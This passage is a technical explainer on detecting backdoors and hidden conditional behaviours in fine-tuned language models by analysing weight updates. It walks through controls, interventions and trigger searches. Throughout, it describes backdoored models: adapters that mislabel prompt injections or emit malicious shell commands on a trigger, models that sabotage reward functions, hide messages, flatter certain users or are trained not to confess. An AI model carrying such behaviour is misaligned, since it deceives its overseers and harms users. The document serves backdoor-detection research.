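Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a constant push towards refusal would raise the loss on the harmless requests. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) tested whether the resulting update responds selectively. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the thing it applies to. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The model had to output a special refusal token for unsafe combinations.

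They computed ΔW for the first MLP matrix of a late layer by subtracting the weights before safety training from the weights after it. They then scaled the activation at the last input token to length one, giving x, and computed σᵢ(vᵢ·x) for the top 15 singular directions of ΔW. The values were larger for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. This difference was greater with more effective training methods and with a higher learning rate.

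Inputs that got past the safety training are even more informative for a detector. One type of disguised unsafe input succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time against a model trained with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. ΔW responded about as weakly to successful attacks as to safe inputs. In these cases the read component's response matched whether the model refused, not whether the request was harmful. But Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, so it isn't clear whether the update responded more strongly to the ones that failed.

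These are full-matrix updates, not LoRA adapters, and the plotted projections come from the artificial language. On Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, Jain and colleagues confirmed that the chat versions' activations separate safe from unsafe prompts. This evidence is weaker because it doesn't show that the update's read directions cause the separation.

### Conditions that nobody intended

Training data can also create a condition by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20 per cent that were for fish dishes contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

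Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat data had a larger effect. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, 22.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned if a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent in every mixture with up to 90 per cent insecure code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats could also still give misaligned answers when prompts contained code-related cues.

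Dubiński and colleagues tested only behaviour, so their results fit two mechanisms. The update may read a cue such as "fishing" or "Python string" directly, as the baking example with mixed data suggests, and a read score could then find the cue. Or the update may add much the same vector everywhere, while later layers make the behaviour conditional on the cue, and a read score would miss it. Mixed data makes selective reading more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

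### Comparing the mean with the variation

Before trusting a read score, one should check how much of the update's output is constant. For each of several hundred varied prompts, take the activation x at the same position, such as the last token, and compute the r values σᵢ(vᵢ·x). Average these lists of values over the prompts to get a mean vector m, and let s² be the average squared distance from m. The constant share is

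|m|² / (|m|² + s²).

The constant share at a given position is the squared length of ΔWμ divided by the average squared length of ΔWx, where μ is the mean of the inputs x at that position. If a rank-one update's output averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the constant share is 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If it averages 1 with a standard deviation of 3, the share is 1/10, or 10 per cent.

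A high constant share doesn't prove that training created a steering vector, because random read directions can produce one too. Their share would be roughly |μ|² divided by the average squared length of x. If the mean vector accounts for 80 per cent of the activations' squared length, for example, a typical random subspace has a constant share of about 80 per cent. A clearly higher share suggests that the update's read directions are more aligned with the mean than random ones would be, and a clearly lower share suggests that they are less aligned.

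The constant share also has to be interpreted alongside the size of the update's output relative to Wx. A dormant backdoor may produce a small, steady output on ordinary prompts and a large one at its trigger. Its constant share on calibration prompts could then be high even though the read score detects the trigger very well.

| Mean output | Variation between prompts | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
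| Large | Small | An always-on update; expect little from the read score |
| Large | Large | A constant push plus a response to content; centre the score and test it |
| Small | Small | A quiet update; a trigger could stand out clearly |
| Small | Large | The update responds to something in ordinary prompts; find out what before setting a threshold |

When the behaviour is known, one should also compare prompts that produce it with similar prompts that don't. Suppose the output averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 1. If the two groups average 9.9 and 10.1, almost none of the variation is related to the behaviour. If they average 9 and 11 with little spread within each group, a centred score separates them well, although the constant share is 99 per cent in both cases.

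The standard deviation can hide rare, strong responses. *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (2026) found that most standardised rank-one responses in a rank-32 adapter for LLaMA-3.1-8B followed a bell curve, but a minority were far too large to fit it. The number of large responses differed widely between tokens. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with each prompt's largest token response and reading the highest-ranked prompts.

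## Testing whether the read component causes the behaviour

A read score can separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones simply because triggers such as "BadMagic" are odd strings. In that case, the score could be just as high for an odd string that never appeared in the adapter's training data, so a high score would be poor evidence that the behaviour is about to appear.

Controls and interventions can both help rule this out. A control changes the prompt or the adapter and compares the scores. An intervention changes the read component while the model runs and counts how often the behaviour appears.

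### Controls for odd text

To test whether backdoor training affects the scores, one can score the same triggered prompts on a benign adapter. This adapter should have the same base model, rank, scale and insertion sites, and be trained on the same data without the poisoned examples. Using the same random seed gives both adapters the same initial A matrix, so a difference in scores can't come from differences in their random initialisation of A.

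The prompt-injection classifiers that Lelle trained from Qwen 2.5 1.5B suit this test. Some were trained with no poisoned examples and others with 3 to 50. The adapters trained with 3, 5 or 10 are also useful controls, because their training data contained the trigger but too few poisoned examples to create a working backdoor. If the trigger scored as high on these adapters as on one with a working backdoor, the score would not be measuring whether the backdoor works.

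The backdoored adapter also needs testing with harmless strings that match the trigger in position, number of tokens and probability under the base model. The invented scores below show how the two controls work together. The scores are in standard deviations above each adapter's average on ordinary prompts.

| Adapter | Ordinary prompt | Rare harmless string | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0 | 6 | 9 |
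| Benign | 0 | 6.5 | 6 |

A test with only ordinary and triggered prompts would show a gap of 9. But the trigger scores only 3 points higher than the rare string on the backdoored adapter, and 0.5 lower on the benign one. Backdoor training therefore accounts for about 3.5 of the 9 points, and the rest comes from the text being unusual. A threshold of 5 would catch the trigger but would also flag the rare string.

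One also has to check how the model answers the supposedly harmless strings. In Llama 3.2 1B, where the backdoor responded to prefixes beginning with "per", Lelle used "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" as a random control phrase. Because it starts with the same token as the trigger, it set off the backdoor 85 to 90 per cent of the time in the two adapters with strong backdoors, so a detector would be right to flag it.

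Near-miss and partial triggers are another control, since they may look much like the trigger without producing the behaviour. For example, if a backdoor needs two phrases together, a good score should be lower when only one is present.

The last control is to group triggered prompts by whether the behaviour occurred. This needs a backdoor that works only some of the time. With 19 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 56 per cent of prompts on average across three of Lelle's adapters. With 25 examples and a rank of 8 instead of 16, it worked on 53 per cent. If the two groups of prompts have the same scores, the score detects the trigger but doesn't predict whether the behaviour will occur.

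Obidov and colleagues report none of these four controls for LoRAScan. They compared triggered prompts with clean ones only in backdoored adapters. The closest they come to a control is a rough grouping by behaviour, which their jailbreaking rates make possible. In that grouping, LoRAScan detected the trigger about equally well whether or not the backdoor worked.

### Harmless suffixes and the leading output direction

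Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, made a comparison close to the harmless-string control, though on the output side of the update. Their main adapter has rank 8 and modifies Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, in which a code comment at the end makes the model output a malicious shell command. They then compared real triggers with polite Chinese suffixes meaning things like "please" and "thank you":

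1. They added each of six suffixes to 12 ordinary instructions, which gave 72 pairs of prompts with and without a suffix.
2. At each adapted matrix, they averaged the input activations over tokens and computed how much the suffix changed the update's output.
3. They subtracted the mean of the 72 changes and found the direction along which the changes varied most.
4. They measured the cosine between this direction and the top output direction of B.

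The median cosine across matrices was 0.92 for the polite suffixes and 0.88 for a set that mixed real triggers with generic strings. On a second adapter, with three different triggers, the polite suffixes gave 0.90. So harmless suffixes aligned with the leading direction at least as well as real triggers.

#### Why a bottleneck has this effect

Every output of the update lies in the column space of B, which here has at most eight dimensions. Two random directions in an eight-dimensional space typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.35, compared with 0.03 in this model's full 896-dimensional residual stream.

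The gains of B then pull the outputs closer together. Let δ be the change that a suffix causes in the r numbers from A, after subtracting the mean change, and let S be the average of δδᵀ over the pairs. The corresponding average for the changes in output is

BSBᵀ.

If δ varies equally in all r directions, S is a multiple of the identity matrix and BSBᵀ is a multiple of BBᵀ. The leading direction is then the top output direction of B, whatever the suffixes are. This can remain true even when the variation is unequal, because B scales the variance along each of its singular directions by the square of the corresponding singular value. In Fu and Gao's adapter, the second singular value of B was typically 0.67 times the first. If variations along different directions are uncorrelated, the variance along the second direction would have to be more than about 2.2 times that along the first to change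 the leading direction.

Suppose that, in a rank-two update, B multiplies the two numbers that A produces by 3 and 1. A polite suffix changes those numbers by (2, 1), and a trigger changes them by (1, −2). The resulting changes in output are (6, 1) and (3, −2). Their cosine similarities with B's top output direction are 0.99 and 0.83, and their cosine similarity with each other is 0.73. A score based on output direction would therefore treat the suffix and the trigger as similar, even though the changes in A's output are perpendicular.

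The argument doesn't depend on backdoors, so it also applies to benign adapters, as Fu and Gao acknowledge. They also trained adapters with other triggers, including business phrases, clauses at the start or middle of a prompt, and sentences with double negation. Polite suffixes still gave median cosines of 0.89 to 0.93 with these adapters, which suggests the alignment comes mainly from B rather than from any resemblance between the suffixes and the trigger.

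#### What the cosines leave open

The figures of 0.88 to 0.92 describe the leading direction over 72 pairs, not the response to a single prompt. For single pairs, Fu and Gao report that the angle to the leading direction has a median tangent of about 1.40 for polite suffixes and 1.39 for the set with triggers, which both correspond to a cosine of about 0.58. Single responses therefore vary considerably in direction, but their typical angle to the leading direction is about the same for both sets.

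The direction of the change in output may therefore not be enough to identify the trigger, but the size of the change might be. A trigger could move the output ten times as far as a polite suffix in the same direction, and cosines would not show the difference. Averaging over tokens could also hide a sharp response at the trigger itself, and subtracting the mean removes any response the suffixes in a set share. A detector that flags any prompt whose output aligns with the update's top direction would probably flag many polite requests, but one that uses the length of the read component at single tokens could still work.

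### The boundary a good score should reproduce

Fu and Gao's polite suffixes are nothing like a trigger in meaning. Lelle's study of near misses is a more demanding test, because some of its prefixes closely resemble the trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", but have little effect. Lelle put 42 prefixes in front of prompt injections and counted how often the adapter labelled them benign. The table gives the averages for a Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples.

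| Prefix | Backdoor behaviour |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
| A different RFC citation with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC citation without a section number | 90% |
| Another technical authority, such as ISO or NIST, with a section number | 17% |
| Another technical authority without a section number | 18% |
| A section number alone | 5% |
| A legal or regulatory citation | 5% |
| A random rare phrase | 3% |
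| A claim of authority | 1% |

The model had learned to respond to "RFC" followed by a number, and the section number made little difference. A good read score for this adapter should be high for the first three rows, much lower for the next two and close to normal for the rest. Each way of missing this boundary has a likely explanation:

- If rare phrases also score high, the score responds to odd text.
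- If only the exact trigger scores high, the detector will miss RFC citations that set off the backdoor almost every time.
- If ISO and NIST citations score as high as RFC ones, the update may respond to citations in general, while later layers or other sites distinguish RFCs from the rest.

One ISO citation produced the behaviour 35 to 38 per cent of the time on the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples, so prefixes don't divide perfectly into triggers and non-triggers. It is better to compare each prefix's average score with how often it produces the behaviour than to label it as one or the other.

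The Llama adapters provide a second test because they learned a different boundary from the same poisoned examples. "PER RFC 8472 SECTION 3.2", in capitals, triggered the backdoor every time on the Qwen adapter with 50 poisoned examples, but only 5 to 8 per cent of the time on the two Llama adapters with strong backdoors. On those two, novel RFC citations with section numbers triggered it 21 to 26 per cent of the time, and similar citations of other authorities did so 43 to 48 per cent of the time. A detector that used only the wording of the prompt could not match the behaviour of both models, so a read score that matched both would be good evidence that it reflects what each adapter learned.

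The boundary also depends on the amount of poisoned data. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53 per cent of the time on one Qwen adapter, and other RFC citations with section numbers worked 26 per cent of the time. With 25 examples, these rates rose to 100 and 92 per cent.

Partial triggers need the same care, because a prompt with only half of the intended trigger may contain everything the model needs to activate the behaviour. Fu and Gao designed a backdoor to work only when two clauses appeared together. With 30 clean training examples of each clause on its own, the second clause alone still triggered the backdoor 92 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the first. With 90 clean examples of each, neither clause triggered it alone, but the two together did so only 25 per cent of the time.

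Lelle's percentages measure the adapter's answers, not its read scores, and Obidov and colleagues compared exact triggers only with clean prompts, so neither result shows whether a read score reproduces this boundary.

### Intervening on the read component

A score could reproduce the boundary and still come from a site that has no effect on the answer. To test whether the read component matters, one has to change it and nothing else. The procedure below does this for one read direction v at one insertion site. It needs triggered prompts and matching prompts with the trigger replaced by a harmless string of the same token length, so that token positions line up. One should choose the site and direction on one set of prompts and run the tests on another, because the best of several thousand directions will look good partly by luck.

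1. **Remove the direction.** Replace ΔW with ΔW(I − vvᵀ), generate answers to the triggered prompts and count how many show the behaviour. Check that the adapter still does its ordinary task.
2. **Transplant the read component.** Record v·h at every prompt token of a triggered run. Then run the matching harmless prompt, and at each token give the update the recorded value in place of its own.
3. **Vary the dose.** Repeat the transplant with a quarter, a half, three quarters and one and a half times the difference between the two values. Plot the rate of the behaviour against the dose.
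4. **Repeat with random directions.** Make changes of equal energy along random directions in the read subspace, and compare the results.

For a LoRA adapter, removing the read direction v means subtracting (Av)vᵀ from A. If v is a right singular vector of ΔW, this deletes exactly one of the update's r rank-one components, including any constant contribution it makes across prompts. Replacing v·h with its average over ordinary prompts, instead of with zero, keeps that constant contribution.

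In the transplant, only the update receives the changed activation. If h_C comes from the harmless prompt and h_T from the triggered one, the original matrix W still receives h_C, and the update receives

h_C + λv(v·h_T − v·h_C),

where λ is the dose. If the dot products are 1 and 6 and the gain is 2, the update's output along u rises from 2 to 7 at half dose and to 12 at full dose. To transplant the whole read component, one replaces vvᵀ with the projection onto the read subspace. At full dose, the update then outputs exactly what it did on the triggered prompt. The change applies only to prompt tokens, and the model generates its answer normally afterwards.

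The doses should stay near values that occur naturally. Results at extreme doses, like those Ward and colleagues needed for steering, are weak evidence of what the update does on real prompts.

#### Matching the energy of random changes

Random directions drawn from the whole input space are a poor comparison for the read directions because the update barely responds to them. Suppose an update has two read directions with gains 4 and 1, and a trigger's activation has length 50 in 4,096 dimensions, with dot products of 3 and 2 with those directions. Removing the top read direction removes an output of length 12. Removing a random direction from the whole space typically removes only about 0.05, so the behaviour survives.

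In a fair comparison, the random direction comes from the read subspace, and the activation is moved along it until the update's output changes by the same length, here 12. For a direction halfway between the two v's, that takes about 4.1 units. Using the same length at every token gives the random change the same energy throughout the prompt.

### What the results would show

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a backdoored shopping assistant tested on 200 prompts per row. Each random comparison uses 20 random directions.

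| Run | Recommends the brand (invented) | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, nothing changed | 96% | The backdoor works |
| Harmless string, nothing changed | 1% | The behaviour is rare without the trigger |
| Trigger, v removed | 11% | The backdoor mostly depends on v |
| Trigger, random changes of equal energy | 90% on average, range 83–95% | Disruption alone does not explain the drop |
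| Harmless string, half dose | 22% | The effect has begun |
| Harmless string, full dose | 71% | The component along v is usually enough |
| Harmless string, one and a half times the dose | 80% | A larger component has a larger effect |
| Harmless string, random changes of equal energy | 2% on average, range 0–5% | The direction matters, not just the size |

It is reasonable to conclude from these results that the read component along v causes most of the behaviour. The full dose produces the behaviour on 71 per cent of prompts, compared with 96 per cent for the real trigger, so other directions, other sites or the base model's own response to the trigger must contribute the rest. With 200 prompts, the margin of error on the 71 per cent is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

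If the update is always on, removing v could still stop the behaviour, because the behaviour depends on the update's constant output. But transplanting the read component into a harmless prompt would change nothing, because that prompt already has the same one. A removal test alone therefore can't distinguish an always-on update from a selective one.

Suppose removing v stops the behaviour, but transplanting the read component from a triggered prompt into an untriggered one doesn't produce it. If the two prompts' read components differ, the behaviour needs something else from the triggered prompt. At a query site, for instance, the missing part may be the trigger's key. Transplanting the read components at several sites together can show whether the update supplies the missing part.

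If removal has little effect but the transplant works, this suggests that several sites carry the same signal and any one of them is enough. The next test is to remove the matching directions at all of those sites together. If neither removal nor transplant has an effect, even when applied to groups of sites, the chosen components probably respond to the trigger without contributing to the answer.

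Random changes may also produce the behaviour as often as the real transplant does, especially when the behaviour is easy to cause by damaging the model. In Lelle's tests, for example, an answer with neither label counted as a successful attack, so a large random change that made the model produce nonsense would have raised the success rate. A stricter count would include only answers that say "benign".

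### Patching whole matrices

Lelle used a related intervention, activation patching, which replaces activations at chosen matrices. The experiment compared two Qwen 2.5 1.5B adapters, one whose training data included 25 poisoned examples and one whose data included none. Lelle first ran the clean adapter on 30 triggered injections and stored the outputs of selected matrices. Lelle then ran the poisoned adapter on the same inputs, replacing its outputs at those matrices with the stored ones across four neighbouring layers at a time. If those matrices carry the backdoor's effect, the attack should fail.

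Without patching, the attack worked on 22 of the 30 inputs. The table gives the results across all 25 groups of four layers.

| Patched matrix | Fewest successes in any group | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last MLP matrix | 1 of 30 (layers 18–21) | 28% |
| MLP gate matrix | 3 of 30 (layers 17–20) | 37% |
| Attention value matrix | 14 of 30 (layers 20–23) | 61% |

The lowest count among 25 groups partly reflects luck, but the averages give the same order. With only one pair of adapters, the order of the two MLP matrices could differ with another seed.

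These results don't yet show that the update at the last MLP matrix reads the trigger. Patching replaced the matrix's whole output, Wh + ΔWh. In the poisoned model, h already carries the effects of earlier updates, so Wh can differ from its value in the clean run even if ΔWh contributes nothing. For example, an update at a gate matrix could respond to "RFC", and the original weights of the last MLP matrix could pass the result on. Patching the last matrix would then stop the attack even though the update to that matrix contributed nothing.

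Lelle's adapters would still be suitable for the read-side tests, starting with the last MLP matrices in layers 18 to 21. Switching off ΔW there while leaving W active would separate the two explanations. If the attack still worked on about 22 of the 30 inputs, the decisive read would probably have happened earlier in the network, and a detector should monitor for it there.

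## Searching for a trigger nobody has told you

Removing or transplanting a read component requires prompts that contain the trigger, but someone who has just downloaded an adapter may have only its weights. To find out which inputs the update responds to, they can rank a large body of text by read score, compare the read directions with vectors whose meaning they know, or search for text that maximises the score.

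### Ranking a corpus

To rank a corpus, you can run the adapted model on it and record the dot product of each token's activation with each read direction. Because the sign of a direction is arbitrary, you then read the texts with the highest and lowest values for each one and look for what they have in common.

Zhong and Raghunathan did this with the write directions that WeightWatch monitors. They tested it on the model trained to forget Harry Potter, and many of its extreme transcripts were about Harry Potter.

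Zhong and Raghunathan then ran a million chat transcripts through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had between 1,000 and 1,250 labelled directions. For each direction, GPT-5.1 summarised the ten highest and ten lowest transcripts in at most ten words, and they counted keywords in the summaries.

| Keyword in the summary | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
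| "multilingual" | 49.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| "refusal" | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| "math" or "formula" | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| "step" | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| "emoji" | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| "Midjourney" (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences matched the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used emoji half the time, OLMo 26 per cent of the time and Llama 6 per cent. The summaries correctly singled out Qwen but did not indicate that OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the word "first", a rough sign of step-by-step working, appeared in 77 per cent of Qwen's answers, 70 per cent of Llama's and 30 per cent of OLMo's.

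OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the findings against a sample of 3,000 examples. Midjourney prompts accounted for three directions despite making up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, while political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent and accounted for none. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on data can leave behaviour largely unchanged, and point out that OLMo remained poor at mathematics despite a fair amount of mathematical training data. They may be right, but this also means the number of directions is a poor guide to what the training data contained.

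The "multilingual" row needs a control, because it is unlikely that half of all directions are about languages. Texts with extreme values may often be multilingual whichever direction one picks. Labelling random directions the same way would show how much of the table reflects fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan, in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring*, also call the approach coarse-grained. It assumes that singular vectors are the right directions to examine, and it can't handle superposition, in which a model represents several features along overlapping directions.

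#### Rare triggers

A corpus search can't find a trigger the corpus doesn't contain, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge. If a phrase occurs in one transcript in a million, a random sample of a million transcripts has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it.

Even when the trigger phrase is in the transcripts, the summaries may leave it out. Zhong and Raghunathan use ten transcripts per summary to reduce noise, because a pattern is likely to appear in the summary only if all ten share it. If only one contains the trigger, the summary will probably describe something else. A trigger has to occur about once in 100,000 transcripts to fill all ten places, and a secret password would be much rarer than that. An auditor looking for backdoors should therefore also read any transcript whose score is far above the next highest.

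One can also add candidate strings to the corpus. Putting each token of a 150,000-token vocabulary in front of the same 20-token prompt means processing about 3 million tokens, far fewer than in a million full transcripts. But this exhaustive approach doesn't extend to phrases, because there are already 22.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens.

Read directions may work better than write directions for this purpose, but WeightWatch's audit doesn't test that.

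### Comparing read directions with tokens and features

In the first layer, the query, key and value matrices usually receive each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token as it enters the model) after normalisation. One matrix multiplication then gives the exact read component of every token in the vocabulary, without running the model on any text.

The comparison becomes less reliable in later layers, because the residual stream also contains everything earlier layers have added. If the embedding has length 1 and the additions have length 3 in a perpendicular direction, the embedding accounts for only a tenth of the squared length. A read direction might then respond to a topic or a whole phrase that no single embedding resembles. The input to an MLP's last matrix is the MLP's hidden layer, so embeddings can't be compared with v there at all. Instead, the largest entries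 of v identify neurons, and one can look for the text that activates them.

LoRA initialises A randomly, which adds noise even in the first layer. For a rank-16 adapter with 4,096 inputs, the read direction's cosine similarity with the trigger's activation can be only about 0.06. About ten unrelated tokens in a vocabulary of 150,000 would score at least that high by chance, so the trigger could easily be missing from the top of the list. Tokens that rank highly at several sites are much stronger candidates, because each site's A starts from different random values.

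#### A trigger found from the weights

Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a public contest to find hidden triggers. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received the weights of three backdoored 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 models, an interface for sending prompts and recording activations, and a smaller warm-up model.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contest entry, subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights and found that fine-tuning had changed only some of the attention matrices. In one model, the leading directions of the first query matrix in layers 3, 4 and 5 all matched tokens containing "O" or ".O". These must be read directions, because that matrix's output has too few dimensions to compare with embeddings. The entrant gave the token lists to Gemini and had a working prompt within a few rounds. When the prompt was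 a small grid of O's and dots, the model calculated the next step of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to their neighbours.

The same approach failed on the other two large models and gave mostly junk on the warm-up model. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports the official results: three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the Game of Life model, and nobody fully identified the other two. The Game of Life trigger may have been unusually easy to spot because it repeats a few distinctive tokens. A trigger made of common words would produce a less recognisable list.

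#### Interpretable features

Sparse autoencoders offer a richer set of vectors for comparison because they assign a direction to each of many learned features. But a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no feature for a trigger that doesn't appear in such text.

Finding a relevant feature may not be enough either. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours and gave an AI investigator tools for finding them. One tool listed the autoencoder features that were active on general prompts. On a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, this tool raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. On a model that hard-codes the answers to programming tests, the list included a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

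### Searching for inputs that maximise the score

An automated search can build its own candidates. It starts from an arbitrary string and changes one token at a time to raise the read score. Testing every possible change to a 20-token string would take about 3 million runs of the model, so the search uses gradients to estimate which changes will help. If gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding of token i, replacing that token with token w changes the score by roughly

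gᵢ · (e_w − eᵢ),

where e_w and eᵢ are the embeddings of the new and old tokens. The search ranks replacements by this estimate, runs the model on the best few hundred, keeps the winner and repeats. Lelle describes gradient-based search as a natural next step for finding triggers.

The search may find a string that produces a larger update output than the trigger does but doesn't produce the behaviour. Suppose an update has gains of 10 and 1 along two input directions, and the backdoor depends on the direction with the smaller gain. The trigger's dot products with the two directions are 0.5 and 8, so the update's output has length 9.4. The search finds a string with dot products of 3 and 0, which gives an output of length 30. This string scores about three times as high as the trigger, but it has no component along the direction the backdoor depends on.

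Nonsense strings can also score highly without containing the trigger. And if the behaviour depends partly on a condition that the base model detects, raising the read score won't satisfy that condition.

Several changes to the search can help:

- Searching each read direction separately stops the direction with the largest gain from dominating.
- Subtracting the score on random subspaces penalises strings that are merely strange.
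- Rewarding a change in the next-token distribution when the adapter is switched on favours strings that affect the model's output.
- Penalising improbable text removes nonsense, but it also removes triggers such as "BadMagic".

The search also needs a score that improves gradually as candidates get closer to the trigger. For Lelle's RFC backdoor, one ISO citation produced the behaviour about a third of the time, so a search that tracked the behaviour could have moved from that citation towards the trigger. The "system override" backdoor had no such near matches outside its own variants, so the behaviour might not change until several words were right. Read scores might rise earlier, but this hasn't been tested. The entrant who solved the Game of Life model also tried a greedy token search and couldn't make it work.

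### Getting the model to produce its own trigger

If the model has memorised parts of its training data, it can generate candidate triggers itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) reports that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and uses methods for extracting memorised data to recover them. It also reports distinctive patterns in the model's output distribution and attention heads when the trigger is present, which you can use to check the candidates.

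Another approach is to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. One AuditBench behaviour is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and behave normally with everyone else. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and none of the tools that examine the model's internals helped. When the model wrote user messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The second version was trained on chat transcripts with a loss computed only on the assistant's messages, so this method can reveal the condition even when the model hasn't been trained to write user messages.

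Read scores can then help sort this output. If a model produces 10,000 user messages, the auditor can start with those that drive the update most strongly compared with messages from the base model.

### Keeping only the strongest component

Another way to learn from the weights is to change the update and see how the model behaves. Rank truncation keeps only the largest singular component of ΔW at each site, so the update there has one read direction and one write direction.

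Its main test used the AuditBench models, which are designed to be hard to question. Some learned their behaviour from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it, and others from 3,000 chat transcripts demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained a second adapter to stop the model from revealing the behaviour, and added its weights to the first adapter's.

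In the rank-truncation experiment, each truncated model answered 15 general questions about possible quirks. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the test counted as a success if any guess was right. The whole experiment was run nine times. The success rate was 85 to 98 per cent for models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38 per cent for those trained on transcripts.

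They had noticed that most of the matrices they examined had stable ranks between 1 and 2, which means the top component holds between half and all of the squared gain. They proposed that this component carries the hidden behaviour, while weaker ones carry the training against confession. They call this explanation unverified and say there is no strong theoretical reason for gradient descent to separate behaviours this way.

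AuditBench adds two adapters together, which makes separation more likely than it would be in an ordinary adapter. For example, if one adapter has a single gain of 10 and the other a single gain of 4, the singular value decomposition of their sum recovers each exactly when their read directions are perpendicular to each other and their write directions are too, but the top component mixes the two when the directions overlap. The second adapter's training also included demonstrations of the hidden behaviour, so even perfect separation of the adapters wouldn't fully separate the behaviour from the training against confession.

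Truncation explains at most part of the high success rate for document-trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool, which generates many passages of raw text without the chat format, already reached 83 to 87 per cent on these models. That test used a different investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

#### What the failures suggest about conditional behaviour

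Rank truncation did worst on behaviours that depend on context. One model with such a behaviour hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is generating training data. Another adds flaws to reward functions, the code that scores an AI during training, so that the AI can earn reward without doing its task. Behaviours that appear in ordinary conversation, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, were much easier to identify.

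There are at least three possible reasons:

- The 15 questions never asked the model to write a reward function or generate training data, so they never met the condition.
- The component that responds to the condition may not be the largest, in which case truncation removes it.
- Models trained on transcripts may be poor at describing what they learned. Before training against confession, they confessed only 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for document-trained models.

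Running the truncated model on prompts that meet the condition would help distinguish these explanations. If it still writes flawed reward functions, the top component is enough for the behaviour, and the problem was the choice of questions. If only the model with the full adapter does, truncation removed something necessary for the behaviour.

The contrast between the two kinds of training fits the distinction between narrow and conditional fine-tunes. The documents all push the model in a similar direction, whereas half of the transcripts are ordinary chats that discourage the behaviour elsewhere. Truncation may therefore work best when the update is nearly always on, when there is least need to find a trigger. This reading is tentative because the two kinds of training also differ in whether they describe the behaviour in words. Truncation partly succeeded with one conditional behaviour,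 flattering Anthropic researchers. The truncated version of that model said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

Keeping only one component is also too strict when an adapter has learned many things. On a model trained to exploit 52 biases in an automated grader, GPT-5 identified none of the biases at rank one and three at each of ranks two and three.

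Amplifying the update can also reveal the behaviour, which can then help you find the trigger. Jane Street's warm-up model recited the golden ratio in words when ΔW was multiplied by about five, and produced gibberish when it was multiplied by ten. The golden ratio led the entrant to try other mathematical constants, and questions about pi often set off the behaviour. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street said general mentions of pi often worked too.

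### Judging a whole adapter from its singular values

A classifier that uses only singular values and similar statistics can flag an adapter as suspicious, but it can't identify which prompts set off the behaviour.

The best published results come from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. An earlier version of their work, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reported 97 per cent accuracy on adapters for one model. The latest version reports 100 per cent, but its test set had only 50 benign adapters per model family, so by the 3/n rule the true false-positive rate for a family could be as high as 6 per cent. The classifier also needs labelled examples for every new model family, and the study used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each.

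The same statistics may not work on adapters trained in other ways. Lelle found that measures of singular-value concentration performed close to chance, although the study had only four clean adapters for comparison. It covered updates throughout the model, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the attention matrices of one late layer, which may explain the difference.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) reports a more extreme failure. Within one training method, a classifier perfectly separated harmful adapters from healthy ones. But it gave every adapter built directly from steering vectors a lower risk score than any harmful adapter from the original method. The steering-vector adapters made the model produce incoherent text, so they aren't realistic attacks, but they show that an adapter can score low simply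 because its training method is unfamiliar.

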